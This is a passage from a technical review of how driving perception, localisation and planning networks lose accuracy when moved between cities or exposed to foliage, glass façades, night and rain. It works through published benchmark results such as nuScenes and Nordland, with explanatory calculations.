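| Months in leaf | Satellite greenness by month, tree species | Match between an old map and a new scan |
| Colour of soil and verges | Satellite images from wet and dry months | Contrast at the edge of the road |
| Glass and polished metal | Sample of street-level images | Missing and false lidar points, reflected sun |
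| Brick, stone and paint | Sample of street-level images | Brightness and texture of façades |

The usual satellite measure of greenness is the normalised difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

N and R are the reflectances in near-infrared and red light. A canopy that reflects 45% of near-infrared and 5% of red light has an index of 0.80, while asphalt that reflects 12% and 10% has an index of 0.09. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in both bands, with pixels 10 metres wide. An engineer can plot the index by month for the pixels along each road. Many roads in Singapore run under evergreen trees and stay green all year, while a road under deciduous trees in Boston is green only from about May to October.

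The index doesn't rise in proportion to canopy cover. With the reflectances above, a pixel that is half canopy and half asphalt has an index of 0.58, and a grass verge there raises it too. Street-level photographs can correct for this. One common measure is the green view index, the share of a picture that plants fill. *DashCam Video* (2025) cites a study that used Google Street View to measure the shade from street trees in Boston. Street-level pictures over-represent summer in some places, as Li and colleagues found in Cambridge when they looked for leafless panoramas to map glare.

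*Automatic Quantification and Visualization of Street Trees* (2022) trains its detector on trunks, so its tree count doesn't depend on leaves, but the count doesn't show how far the branches reach over the road. Knowing the species is more useful than a count because species determines which months a tree is in leaf. *Automatic Large Scale Detection of Red Palm Weevil Infestation* (2021) describes earlier work that sorted trees into 140 species from aerial and street-level images.

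To check façade materials, a person can label a random sample of street-level images. If 20% of 400 images show mostly glass, the true share is probably between 16% and 24%. The sample should come from the streets where the fleet will drive, because a city's glass façades are often concentrated in a few business districts.

### Leaves in the camera image

Sunlight that passes through a small gap in a canopy forms a round image of the sun on the road. The sun is about half a degree wide, so a gap 8 metres up makes a spot 7 centimetres across when the sun is overhead, and a larger one when it is lower. Many lane lines are only 10 to 15 centimetres wide. If the paint reflects 50% of the light and the asphalt 10%, and shaded areas get a tenth of the light that sunlit ones do, a sunlit spot of asphalt is twice as bright as the shaded paint beside it. This reverses the contrast a lane detector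 normally relies on.

*One year in a forest* notes that ordinary automatic exposure cannot handle these rapid changes of light under summer canopies. But shadows can also help visual odometry, which estimates a car's motion by following points from one image to the next. On one loop in *4Seasons* (2023), a benchmark recorded in and around Munich, the ORB-SLAM3 software met the medium accuracy standard on 65.3% of stretches in sunny weather and 24.0% under cloud. The paper suggests that shadows gave the road more texture to follow. The sunny drive was in March and the cloudy one in May, so the leaves differed too.

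However, shadows can't serve as map landmarks because they move. When the sun is high around noon, the shadow of a canopy 8 metres above the ground shifts by about 2 metres an hour.

The colour of plants and soil also varies by region and month. Unwatered grass in coastal California is green in winter and yellow in summer, so a network trained there in one season may detect the edge of the road less reliably in the other. Red tropical soil beside a road can have the same effect on a network trained on green verges. These effects are plausible, but colour changes don't remove information from the image, so varied training data should reduce the effects.

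Leaves that hide a traffic signal do remove information, and a better-trained detector can't restore it. Suppose a signal is 5 metres high, the camera is at 1.5 metres, and a branch 10 metres before the signal hangs down to 4 metres. The branch blocks the camera's view of the signal until the car is 35 metres away. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 31 metres to stop on a wet road, as in the earlier fog example, which leaves only 4 metres to recognise a red light. In winter, the same signal may be visible from 100 metres. A hedge can hide a pedestrian in the same way.

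Few published studies measure how often this happens. A team can log the distance at which its detector first finds each known sign and signal, then compare the distances before and after the trees come into leaf.

Fallen leaves cover lane markings and kerbs as snow does, though usually in patches. The amount of leaf cover depends on street cleaning as well as on trees. *One year in a forest* points out that upkeep in cities stops leaves and snow from building up, which makes seasonal change milder there than on forest roads. The survey should therefore include the city's autumn sweeping schedule.

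### Leaves in the lidar's beam

A leaf can appear dark in a camera image but bright in a lidar scan. Chlorophyll absorbs most red and blue light but very little near-infrared, which scatters among the leaf's cells and back out. A green leaf typically reflects about 10% of visible light and 45% of light at 905 nanometres. In clear air, a 905-nanometre lidar can therefore detect a large leaf about twice as far away as a dark coat of the same size that reflects 10%. At 1550 nanometres, water in the leaf absorbs some of the light, and the reflectance is closer to 25%.

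A hedge with gaps splits a pulse. If leaves fill a fraction f of the beam, the object behind receives the other 1 − f. Light that got in through a gap can return through the same gap, so the hedge takes its share only once, unlike fog or slush on the sensor. The two echoes go as

P_leaves ∝ f · ρ_leaves / R₁² and P_object ∝ (1 − f) · ρ_object / R₂²

where R₁ and R₂ are the distances to the leaves and the object. Take a hedge 26 metres away that fills 60% of the beam, and a pedestrian in a dark coat 4 metres behind it. The leaves return an echo nine times as strong as the coat's. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo records the hedge and no pedestrian. One that also keeps the last echo may record both, but the coat's echo is as weak as it would be in the open at 47 metres, just inside the Velodyne's 50-metre range for dark targets. If the pedestrian stands closer to the hedge, the two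 echoes can merge.

The same splitting affects aerial lidar surveys. *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which ground maps had a typical height error of 0.11 metres under bare deciduous trees and 0.23 metres when the trees were in leaf. Ontario's mapping programmes normally survey in spring, before the leaves open. These surveys can show where crowns reach over roads, but not how dense the crowns are in July.

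Leaves also change the point cloud a car uses to locate itself. Dannaoui, Laconte and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where Localization Fails*, scanned two routes in Clermont-Ferrand every week from February to April, as bare trees came into leaf. They counted a point as changed if it lay more than 0.3 metres from anything in the reference map. On the route through a wooded park, the median share of changed points was 0.3% one week after the reference scan and 1.6% in the last week, after rain and warm weather. On a university campus, the median ranged from 1.7% to 3.1%. Parked vehicles contributed to the campus figures, and a large truck helped push the share at one place to 9.5%.

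To measure the effect on localisation, Dannaoui and colleagues used iterative closest point matching, which pairs each point in a scan with the nearest point in the map, moves the scan to bring the pairs together, and repeats. The more reliable version, which measures the distance to a local surface instead of a single point, had errors of 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The test compared only the first two weeks, and the trees were pruned between them, so it did not measure the effect of spring leaves. It also used simulated scans with added noise and had no comparison in which the surroundings stayed the same.

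### Localisation across the seasons

Season seems to have little effect on visual localization in streets lined with buildings. *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (2017) tested older methods of locating a camera on recordings from the Oxford RobotCar, an autonomous car that repeated a 10-kilometre route for a year. One method, Active Search, placed 95.5% of overcast summer images and 93.8% of overcast winter images within 5 metres and 10° of their true position and orientation. It placed only 69.1% of images taken in direct sun, which overexposed some of them. The paper attributes the small seasonal effect to façades, which dominated most of the images and hardly changed.

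The results were very different in Pittsburgh, where the same benchmark includes suburbs and parks. The benchmark uses a reference map built in April, when the trees were bare, and allows errors of up to 0.25 metres and 2°.

| Method | Trees in leaf | Partly in leaf | Bare trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search, single images | 28.8% | 25.1% | 52.5% |
| Single images, with the nearby map images supplied | 55.4% | 52.4% | 70.8% |
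| Active Search, image sequences | 86.6% | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Leaves almost halved the success rate of Active Search on single images. On image sequences, Active Search did better when the trees were in leaf than when they were bare, because a few correct matches in each image add up. The sequence result is optimistic, since the method mostly received the exact motion of the car between images. Even so, a large loss on single images doesn't imply an equal loss for a car that records continuously.

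Using lidar instead of a camera doesn't guarantee better place recognition when foliage changes. The NCLT dataset contains 27 runs by a wheeled robot over 15 months on a University of Michigan campus. *Camera-LiDAR Fusion with Latent Contact for Place Recognition in Challenging Cross-Scenes* (2023) used it to test methods trained without foliage. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, a camera method scored 0.723 and two lidar methods scored 0.713 and 0.875. The two lidar methods therefore differed more from each other than either did from the camera method.

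One solution is to use objects that stay the same when leaves fall. *Long-Term Urban Vehicle Localization Using Pole Landmarks Extracted from 3-D Lidar Scans* (2019) locates the NCLT robot from upright poles, and *TreeLoc++* (2026) uses tree trunks in forests, including a forest recorded again after two years. Another is to update the map, as *ROLL* (2022) does by starting with an NCLT map from one January day and adding temporary maps as the surroundings change.

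In 4Seasons, the best camera method placed an average of 40.3% of images within 0.1 metres and 1°, but only 8.0% in the countryside. This gap doesn't measure the effect of foliage, because the countryside test images were taken on a cloudy, snowy January day and the fields look much alike. The old-town images, which also scored below average, were taken at night.

Film of Nordland, a 729-kilometre Norwegian railway route recorded in all four seasons, most clearly separates the effects of leaves and snow. *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modelling via Matrix Factorisation for Visual Place Recognition* (2025) tested methods that match a picture to reference pictures of known places. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose best match in the summer film showed the right place.

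| Season of the picture | EigenPlaces | MixVPR | NetVLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 94.3 | 95.8 | 69.1 |
| Spring | 82.6 | 91.6 | 42.9 |
| Winter | 59.3 | 78.4 | 18.2 |

The two newer methods, EigenPlaces and MixVPR, failed on only about 5% of autumn pictures but on 22% to 41% of winter ones. Snow therefore appears to cause many more failures than autumn colour, at least along this railway. An avenue of deciduous trees might change more between summer and autumn. The best recent methods cope well even with snow. Kim, Jung and Kim (2026), in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, matched Nordland's summer pictures to winter ones with eleven methods, whose success rates ranged from 22.7% to 96.0%.

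Lidar results from the Canadian forest support the same conclusion. In *One year in a forest*, one lidar method located the robot on maps from other seasons with an error below 2% of the distance travelled in all but two cases, both involving winter. Neither camera method completed a run on a map from a different day. The roads were unlit and had few distinctive landmarks, so they are probably harder for cameras than city streets.

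### Glass and polished cladding

A pane of clear glass reflects about 8% of the light that strikes it squarely, and most of the rest passes through. A lidar pulse can therefore go through a shopfront and return from a shelf inside. The reflected part travels away from the lidar unless the beam hits the glass squarely, so a shopfront can look like the empty gap described earlier.

The reflected part can also hit a parked van and return by way of the glass. The lidar then misplaces the echo, as it does with the underground points on wet roads, and records a second van as far behind the glass as the real van is in front of it. Researchers call this false object a ghost.

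The light reflects off the glass twice, so if the glass reflects a fraction r each time, the ghost's echo keeps r² of its power. The lidar can then detect the ghost at path lengths up to r times its normal range. With the Velodyne's 120-metre range for bright targets, that is only about 10 metres for a pane struck head-on. But the beam meets panes ahead of a car at a glancing angle. If the lidar is 5 metres from a row of shopfronts, its beam strikes a pane 19 metres ahead at 75° from the perpendicular. At that angle clear glass reflects nearly 40% of the light, and ghosts can appear at path lengths of up to about 45 metres. Polished metal that reflects 70% would extend that to 84 metres. Many office windows have coatings that reflect the sun's heat, and these can reflect more near-infrared than visible light, so a façade may reflect the lidar's beam more strongly than a photograph suggests.

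On a straight street, most ghosts appear inside buildings, so software with a good map can discard them. On a bend, a glass façade can face the traffic, and a ghost car may seem to approach from beyond the building.

*GRAR* (2026) removes ghosts by estimating where the glass is, then looking for the points that are reflections. Its tests use tripod-mounted scanners and include only two street scenes. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) explains why methods for such scanners often fail on moving lidars. These methods recognise a ghost by comparing it with the real object, but a moving lidar with a limited field of view seldom captures both at once. A spinning roof lidar should have less of this problem because it scans in all directions.

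Measured error rates for cars on glass-fronted streets are scarce. *3DRef* (2024) provides 48,024 labelled point clouds with separate labels for glass, mirrors, ghosts and objects behind glass, but all of them come from indoor spaces. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) sets its simulator to turn 50% of the points that hit a glossy wall into ghosts, so that figure can't serve as an estimate for a real city.

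For cameras, a shopfront can contain the image of a pedestrian or a car, which a detector may report as real. A façade can also reflect the sun into a camera that faces away from it. If the sun's azimuth is A and a vertical façade faces azimuth n, the reflected sun appears at azimuth

2n − A + 180°

and at the same height as the real one. In the earlier Cambridge example, the December sun at 15:00 stands at 225°. A south-facing glass front (n = 180°) makes a second sun appear at 315°, so drivers heading northwest can meet glare too. Even a reflection of 8% is enough to saturate the pixels. For a district with many glass towers, an engineer should add these directions to the glare map.

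Brick, rough stone and matte paint scatter light widely and cause few such problems. They can still affect exposure, since a white wall may reflect several times as much light as dark brick, but they give a car stable landmarks year-round.

### One network in Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *No More Discrimination*, tested how well segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, transfers between cities. They trained a network on Cityscapes, a European dataset, and tested it on 100 Google Street View images each from Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei, which they labelled with 13 classes. The average intersection over union (IoU) across classes was 64.6 in Frankfurt, the in-domain score, and between 35.1 and 39.2 in the other four cities.

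Chen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to visual differences such as Taipei's shop signs and scooters. They also say the drop grows with distance from Frankfurt, but in their results Tokyo scored highest of the four cities, even though it is much farther away than Rome.

They then measured how much local training helped. For each city, they trained the model further on 90 of its images, tested it on the other 10, and repeated this until every image had been tested. Averaged over the four cities, the score rose from 37.8 to 46.9, recovering only a third of the loss relative to Frankfurt. The rest of the loss could come from the small training set, harder streets or the different camera, since Street View pictures don't look like those from the Cityscapes car.

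The class scores give more direct evidence about trees and walls. The table shows their averages over the four cities and adds a newer network from *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations* (2021), which was also trained on Cityscapes, without images from the target cities.

| Class | 2017 network | 2017 network, local training | Newer network, no local images |
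|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 71.1 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Building | 77.1 | 84.8 | 83.7 |
| Road | 76.3 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| Pavement | 25.3 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Person | 27.5 | 35.4 | 43.1 |
| Motorcycle | 8.6 | 31.4 | 34.1 |
| All 13 classes | 37.8 | 46.9 | 48.5 |

Vegetation and buildings were among the easiest classes. Local training raised the score for vegetation by 10 points and for buildings by 8, close to the average gain of 9, but it raised the scores for pavements by 15 and motorcycles by 23. These results don't indicate that labelling plants and façades was the network's main difficulty, though unfamiliar plants and façades may still have made other classes harder to recognise.

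The greatest loss on vegetation was in Taipei, where the 2017 network scored 60.3 before local training and 76.2 after it. The newer network scored 78.3 there without local training. The loss from unfamiliar plants can therefore depend on the network, so a figure from an old model may not apply to a new one.

Chen and colleagues also developed a method that adapts a network to a city that has no labelled images. A second network, the discriminator, uses the first network's internal features to predict whether an image comes from the source or the target city, and the first network learns to make this difficult. The method then repeats this for each class. It also compares Street View pictures of the same place from different dates. Matching regions are probably static, so the network learns not to label them as cars or people.

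| City | 2017 network | 2017 network, adapted | Newer network | Newer network, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 38.2 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Rio | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 52.3 |
| Tokyo | 39.2 | 42.8 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 39.6 | 46.3 | 50.0 |

In every city, replacing the network helped more than adapting the old one. *TransAdapt* (2023), which adapts a network while it is in use, reports scores between 45.2 and 50.6 for one version of its method. Its gains are smaller when adapting between real cities than when adapting from synthetic to real images. *CityGen* (2026) instead re-renders training images in the target city's style, which raised detection mAP from 10.2 to 13.1 in its cross-city test.

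### Recognisable differences and harmful ones

A classifier can often identify a city from its plants and façades. This accuracy shows only that the pictures differ, which doesn't mean the differences harm a driving model. For example, a car detector's output may not depend on whether the tree behind a car is a palm or a maple.

In the Waymo recordings, Kirkland, with its tall conifers, looks very different from suburban Phoenix, and a classifier would easily tell them apart. Yet the lidar detector that Xu and colleagues trained in the source cities lost only 0.6 points on dry-weather recordings from Kirkland. The dry sample was small, but it gives no sign that the trees hurt detection much.

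Chen and colleagues' adaptation method is a more direct test, because its first step makes the cities harder to tell apart. That step raised the average score by only 2.6 points, about a tenth of the loss relative to Frankfurt. It also lowered the score for sky in all four cities, by as much as 9.5 points in Tokyo, so removing a recognisable difference can also remove information the network needs.

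Whether a difference does harm also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues used summer pictures from Nordland to search for the same places among winter pictures. Two methods, SALAD-CM and SelaVPR++, each succeeded 96.0% of the time. When the researchers added summer pictures of other places to the search, the success rate fell to 87.7% for SALAD-CM and 70.4% for SelaVPR++, because the methods sometimes ranked a summer picture of the wrong place above a winter picture of the right one.

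Kim and colleagues also tested ways to remove information about season or light. One of them, INLP, trains a simple classifier to recognise the condition from the list of numbers that describes each picture, removes the direction in those numbers that the classifier used, and repeats this 35 times. The measure of success is the place-recognition score, which improved in many of the tests.

An engineer could apply the same method to a driving model's internal features. If the classifier can no longer recognise the condition and the driving score stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that information. The labels should be "in leaf" and "bare" within one city, since labels for Boston and Singapore would also capture which side of the road people drive on.

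Paired drives are simpler and measure the loss directly. The sun's path over Boston is almost the same on 10 April, when most trees are bare, and 1 September, when they are in full leaf. A team can drive one route at the same solar time on both dates, under similar cloud, and compare detection scores on streets with and without trees. The treeless streets show how much the score changed for other reasons, such as traffic. Repeating the drive several times around each date would reduce the influence of chance.

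The result can then go into the weighted sum used for low sun. Suppose a detector loses 3 points under leaves, and canopy covers 10% of the driving distance in the source city and 40% in the target city. The expected loss from the move is (0.40 − 0.10) × 3, or 0.9 points. Glass facades are there all year, so glass-fronted streets have to be compared with brick-fronted streets that have similar traffic, which is a weaker test.

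## Comparing drops in real recordings from two cities

Moving to a new city changes appearance, roads and behaviour at once. To compare the resulting drop in performance with the drops caused by rain or darkness, researchers need recordings from the same sensors in different cities, in rain and at night. nuScenes provides these recordings, from cars with six cameras.

The shared sensor design matters because scores can fall further when the cameras change too. In *HierDAMap*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw road boundaries, pedestrian crossings and lane dividers on a top-down map. After training in Boston, it averaged an IoU of 10.8 in Singapore. After training on nuScenes, it averaged 4.7 on Argoverse, whose cars carry seven cameras in different positions. The second test changed both the cameras and the cities, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

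Each nuScenes recording also has a short written description. *DualCross* (Man, Gui and Wang, 2023) used keywords in these descriptions to separate night from day and rain from dry weather, and Li and colleagues followed the same division. Shared test sets make papers easier to compare, but several papers end up relying on the same few hundred recordings, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets.

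### Night, rain and Singapore on one network

The comparison by Man and colleagues is still unusually clear, although the networks they used are now old. Their main baseline, Lift-Splat-Shoot, dates from 2020. It estimates how far away each image pixel is likely to be and projects the image features onto a grid of the ground around the car. The grid measures 100 by 100 metres, with half-metre cells, and the network labels vehicles, road and lane markings.

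They trained this network separately on daytime, dry and Boston recordings, then tested the three versions on night, rain and Singapore recordings respectively, without further training. The table gives the IoU for each class and how far the night and Singapore scores fall below the rain score.

| Test | Vehicles | Road | Lane markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 27.8 | 71.0 | 16.8 |
| Day to night | 6.7 | 41.2 | 7.1 |
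| Boston to Singapore | 17.6 | 38.2 | 10.6 |
| Night compared with rain | −76% | −42% | −58% |
| Singapore compared with rain | −37% | −46% | −37% |

The last two rows use the rain score as the reference for every drop. A true relative drop needs an in-domain score, but the results tables list only scores in the new conditions. If rain makes the task harder, as seems likely, the in-domain scores are higher and the true drops are larger than these percentages. The order of the three conditions within each column doesn't depend on the reference.

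Rain caused the smallest drop in every column. Night caused the largest drop for vehicles and lane markings, and the move to Singapore caused the largest for road. The order was the same for two other networks, OFT and MonoLayout. OFT's road score, for example, was 79.8 in rain, 40.5 at night and 37.9 in Singapore.

The road score may be low because the network has to label road it can't see, behind parked cars and around corners. It fills these gaps with the road shapes it learned in training. A car in the lane nearest the kerb has most of the road to its left in Boston but to its right in Singapore.

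### How much of the Singapore drop is darkness?

Man and colleagues point out that all the Boston recordings were made in daytime, while the Singapore ones include both day and night. The Boston-trained network was therefore trained without any night recordings, so part of its drop in Singapore is due to darkness rather than the change of city.

A rough calculation can test whether darkness explains all of it. Suppose that the new city did no harm in itself, so that the network matched its rain score in Singapore by day and its night score after dark. The share of night recordings needed to produce the measured vehicle score would be

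(27.8 − 17.6) / (27.8 − 6.7) = 48%

The same calculation gives 64% for lane markings and 110% for road. The true share is the same for all three classes and can't exceed 100%, so darkness alone doesn't explain the results. This is clearest for road, where the day-trained network scored higher at night (41.2) than the Boston-trained one did across all of Singapore (38.2).

The calculation is approximate because IoU over a mixed set of recordings isn't an exact average of the day and night scores. The day-trained network's training data also included daytime Singapore, so a Boston-trained network might do worse there at night. But even if the Boston-trained network detected no road in the dark, 46% of the Singapore recordings would have to be from night drives to explain the road score. Anyone with the dataset can count the night recordings from the written descriptions, or test the network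 on daytime Singapore alone.

nuScenes has no night recordings from Boston, so every night test on it uses recordings from Singapore, while the daytime training data come from both cities. A low night score may therefore partly reflect Singapore's streets as well as the darkness.

Man and colleagues first tried to adapt the network with adversarial training, the discriminator method that Chen and colleagues used in Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei. This lowered the road score in Singapore from 38.2 to 31.4. They attribute the drop to the mix of day and night in the target data, which interfered with the discriminator. Adapting the network first to the city and then to the full Singapore data raised the score to 41.5. Their complete method, which also learns from lidar in the source city, reached 43.1.

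### Does the ranking hold in other papers?

Three other papers tested unadapted networks on similar divisions of nuScenes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BEVUDA++*, tested the camera detector BEVDepth. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DA-BEV*, tested another, PETR, and transferred it from Singapore to Boston instead. Li and colleagues tested Lift-Splat-Shoot in both directions on two mapping tasks: the line drawing described above, and labelling six classes of ground, including road, pavement and car parks.

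| Network and score | Rain | Night | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth, NDS | 26.8 | 5.0 | 17.4 | – |
| PETR, NDS | 32.8 | 22.4 | – | 21.7 |
| PETR, mAP | 24.8 | 15.9 | – | 16.5 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot, six ground classes, IoU | 34.2 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot, three line classes, IoU | 16.8 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 6.4 |

Rain caused the smallest drop in every row. The order of night and city was less consistent. Night was far worse than the change of city for BEVDepth, but PETR lost about as much in the other city as it did at night.

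Li and colleagues' test contradicts the road result from *DualCross*. The same type of network, with the same image size, scored 32.8 for drivable area at night and 40.2 in Singapore, whereas Man and colleagues had found night three points better than Singapore. The two papers' night scores differ by more than eight points, so a three-point difference is too small to show whether darkness or a new city harms road labelling more.

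The effect of night also depends heavily on the detector. BEVDepth had an mAP of 1.2 at night, so it found almost nothing, while PETR had 15.9. PETR used a larger image network, but it still scored at least 10.6 with one of the same type as BEVDepth's. A night drop measured on one of these detectors would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

Zhang and colleagues also added synthetic fog to the nuScenes images at several densities. BEVDepth's NDS was 22.1 in light fog, 15.9 in medium fog and 9.0 in the densest fog. Its Singapore score of 17.4 falls between the scores for light and medium fog. With a larger image network, BEVDepth scored higher in medium fog (20.2) than in Singapore (18.7), so this order isn't stable either.

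### From Singapore to Boston

The reverse transfer, from Singapore to Boston, is a better check on the night confound. The Singapore training data include both day and night, but the Boston test images are all in daylight, so darkness can't lower the test scores. Both PETR and Lift-Splat-Shoot still scored far below their rain results.

Darkness could still have an indirect effect, because the night recordings leave fewer daytime examples to learn from. Singapore also supplies less data overall. Fang and colleagues put Boston's share of the nuScenes training set at 55.8%, which leaves 44.2% for Singapore. The models in the rain and night tests were trained on recordings from both cities.

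Differences in traffic also seem to contribute to the drop in Boston. The Singapore-trained PETR scored zero there on trailers and construction vehicles, as did every adapted version, probably because Singapore's recordings contain too few of these vehicles. No correction for light or vegetation would fix this. Leaving out both classes raises the mAP to 20.6 in Boston, 19.8 at night and 29.8 in rain, so the ranking doesn't depend on them.

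Among other classes, some were harder to detect at night and others in a new city. PETR's average precision for traffic cones was 2.8 at night and 35.8 in Boston, while for motorcycles it was 22.0 at night and 4.1 in Boston. Cones are small and hard to see in the dark, but they look much the same in both cities. Motorcycles may differ more between the cities in how they look, where they ride and how common they are. The night test was also in Singapore, and the detector's training data already included local motorcycles by day.

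If the city drop came mainly from appearance, methods that make the network represent the two cities' images similarly should recover much of it. The results are mixed, with two methods helping more at night than between cities and a third doing the reverse. *DualCross*'s complete method raised the road score by 10.6 points at night and 4.9 in Singapore. Li and colleagues' method raised the average for six ground classes by 11.1 points at night, 6.6 from Boston to Singapore and 4.7 in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues raised PETR's NDS by 4.5 points at night and 6.6 between cities. These methods also train on the target images in other ways, so they may correct for more than appearance.

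### Planners in the other city

A planner's output depends on how people drive as well as on what the cameras see. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) trained two planners, SparseDrive and VAD, in one city and tested them in the other, then trained each further on labelled recordings from the target city. The table gives the planners' results without the paper's own method.

| Planner and direction | L2 error, zero-shot (m) | L2 error, local training (m) | Collision rate, zero-shot | Collision rate, local training |
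|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 | 0.544 | 0.174% | 0.114% |
| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 | 0.671 | 0.241% | 0.122% |
| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 | 1.193 | 0.430% | 0.263% |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 | 1.105 | 0.224% | 0.190% |

The locally trained scores help show whether one city is simply harder. After local training, SparseDrive's error was lower in Singapore than in Boston, so hard streets don't explain its zero-shot error in Singapore. VAD's error after local training was slightly higher in Singapore.

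In Singapore, SparseDrive's zero-shot error was 66% higher than its error after local training, and in Boston it was 51% higher. For VAD, the differences were only 4% and 5%. These small differences don't mean that VAD transfers well, because ordinary further training missed much of the possible improvement. With the method from *RoCA* and the same local labels, VAD's error in Singapore fell to 0.946 metres.

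The method stores 7,168 learned descriptions of driving situations, each paired with a path from human driving. For a new scene, it predicts a path from the most similar stored situations using a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that also estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Used only during training in Boston, the method reduced SparseDrive's zero-shot error in Singapore from 0.904 to 0.791 metres and VAD's collision rate there from 0.430% to 0.211%.

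A small amount of local data helped the Singapore-trained planner in Boston more than it helped the Boston-trained planner in Singapore. With a random 5% of the target city's training data, ordinary further training reduced SparseDrive's error in Boston from 1.014 to 0.767 metres, which is 72% of the improvement from using all the data. In Singapore, the same share reduced the error only from 0.904 to 0.891 metres, or 4% of the full improvement. The Singapore-trained planner may have adapted faster because it had already seen more varied light, but one pair of cities isn't enough to confirm this.

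### Three districts of one city

Fang and colleagues tested a Boston-trained SparseDrive in three Singapore districts and measured L2 errors of 1.06 to 1.32 metres. Even the lowest is 17% above the 0.904 metres that Yasarla and colleagues measured for the same type of planner across all of Singapore. Differences in training and scoring can therefore considerably change how large the drop between cities appears.

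The collision rate was about five times as high in Holland Village (0.51%) as in Queenstown (0.10%). All three districts have the same climate and traffic rules, so neither can explain the difference. Different shares of night recordings might explain it, but the paper doesn't separate day from night within each district.

Night recordings alone are unlikely to explain the differences between districts, because the L2 errors don't follow the same pattern as the collision rates. If the districts differed only in their share of night recordings, both measures should rise in proportion to that share. One-North's collision rate, 0.45%, is 85% of the way from Queenstown's to Holland Village's, so its L2 error should also be 85% of the way, at about 1.28 metres. It is 1.06 metres, slightly below Queenstown's.

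Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The usual nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames. If the test used that set and Singapore's share is the same as in training, each Singapore district has about 900 frames on average. A rate of 0.10% is then about one frame, and 0.51% is four or five. Frames are half a second apart, so a single difficult manoeuvre could produce several collisions.

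Another result in the same paper shows how unstable these rates are. Fang and colleagues selected scenes in which the car interacts closely with other road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. In these scenes, the Boston-trained planner had a collision rate of 1.15% on the original images and 0.19% on artificially brightened versions. Brightening is unlikely to make a planner six times safer, so a few frames probably account for the difference.

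The paper mainly presents a method that adapts a planner while it drives. The method adjusts 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters, using two signals that need no labels. These are the planner's confidence in the objects it detects and whether the car's actual position matches the position predicted a moment earlier. The method removed 10% of the rise in L2 error in Holland Village, 21% in Queenstown and 36% in One-North.

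That gain may be smaller in a real car. A human drove in the recordings, so the second signal shows the planner where a competent local driver went. A car that follows its own plan will often end up near the predicted position even if the plan was poor. Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, and the overall driving score improved for all five models, but those tests used image noise rather than a new city.

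### Synthetic weather beside a real move

The same paper tested six planners on nuScenes images with synthetic fog, snow and brightening at severity level 5. The table gives the L2 error in metres, averaged over one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Original images | Fog | Snow | Brightening | Rise in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 2% |
| UniAD | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 26% |
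| SparseDrive | about 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 | about 40% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 67% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 81% |
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 5.77 | 7.69 | 4.06 | 134% |

For SparseDrive, moving from Boston to Singapore raised L2 error by 74% to 116%, more than any of the three image changes. Its collision rates followed a different order, at 0.49% in snow, nearly the same as in Holland Village, and 0.20% with brightening, twice the rate in Queenstown. For the other planners, snow raised L2 error by 2% to 134%, so with a different planner, synthetic snow could look harmless or worse than a new city.

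The comparison is rough for several reasons. The planners in the weather tests used published weights, normally trained on both cities, while the transferred SparseDrive was trained only on Boston. The weather tests compare each image with an altered copy of itself, but the city test compares different streets. The severity level is a setting in an image-editing library and doesn't correspond to measured visibility or snow depth.

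Scoring may also differ. Fang and colleagues report that SparseDrive's error on unaltered images is 1.13 metres when measured only at exactly one, two and three seconds, and about 0.6 metres when averaged over the path up to each of those times. The city results are given without the scoring method. The Boston error of 0.61 metres suggests averaging. If so, comparing it with the 1.13 metres would make it look as though training on less data had nearly halved the error.

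A planner can also have a low L2 error without seeing the road. AD-MLP, a small planner that receives the car's own motion and no camera images, had an error of 0.66 metres in Yasarla and colleagues' comparison, against 0.65 for SparseDrive. On most stretches of road, continuing at the current speed and in the current direction is a good prediction. On 689 frames in which the car has to turn, AD-MLP's collision rate rose to 1.40%, while SparseDrive's was 0.31%. A planner that relies heavily on the car's own motion could therefore appear almost unaffected by snow. This might explain why CoIRL-AD's L2 error hardly changed in snow although its collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.53%.

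Results on synthetically darkened images need the same caution. In *RoCA*, SparseDrive's error was 0.577 metres on artificially darkened images, lower than the 0.65 metres on the originals. Darkening adds no information, so the two tests probably differ in some other way. A darkened daytime photograph may also keep detail that a camera would lose to noise on a real street at night.

### What two cities can establish

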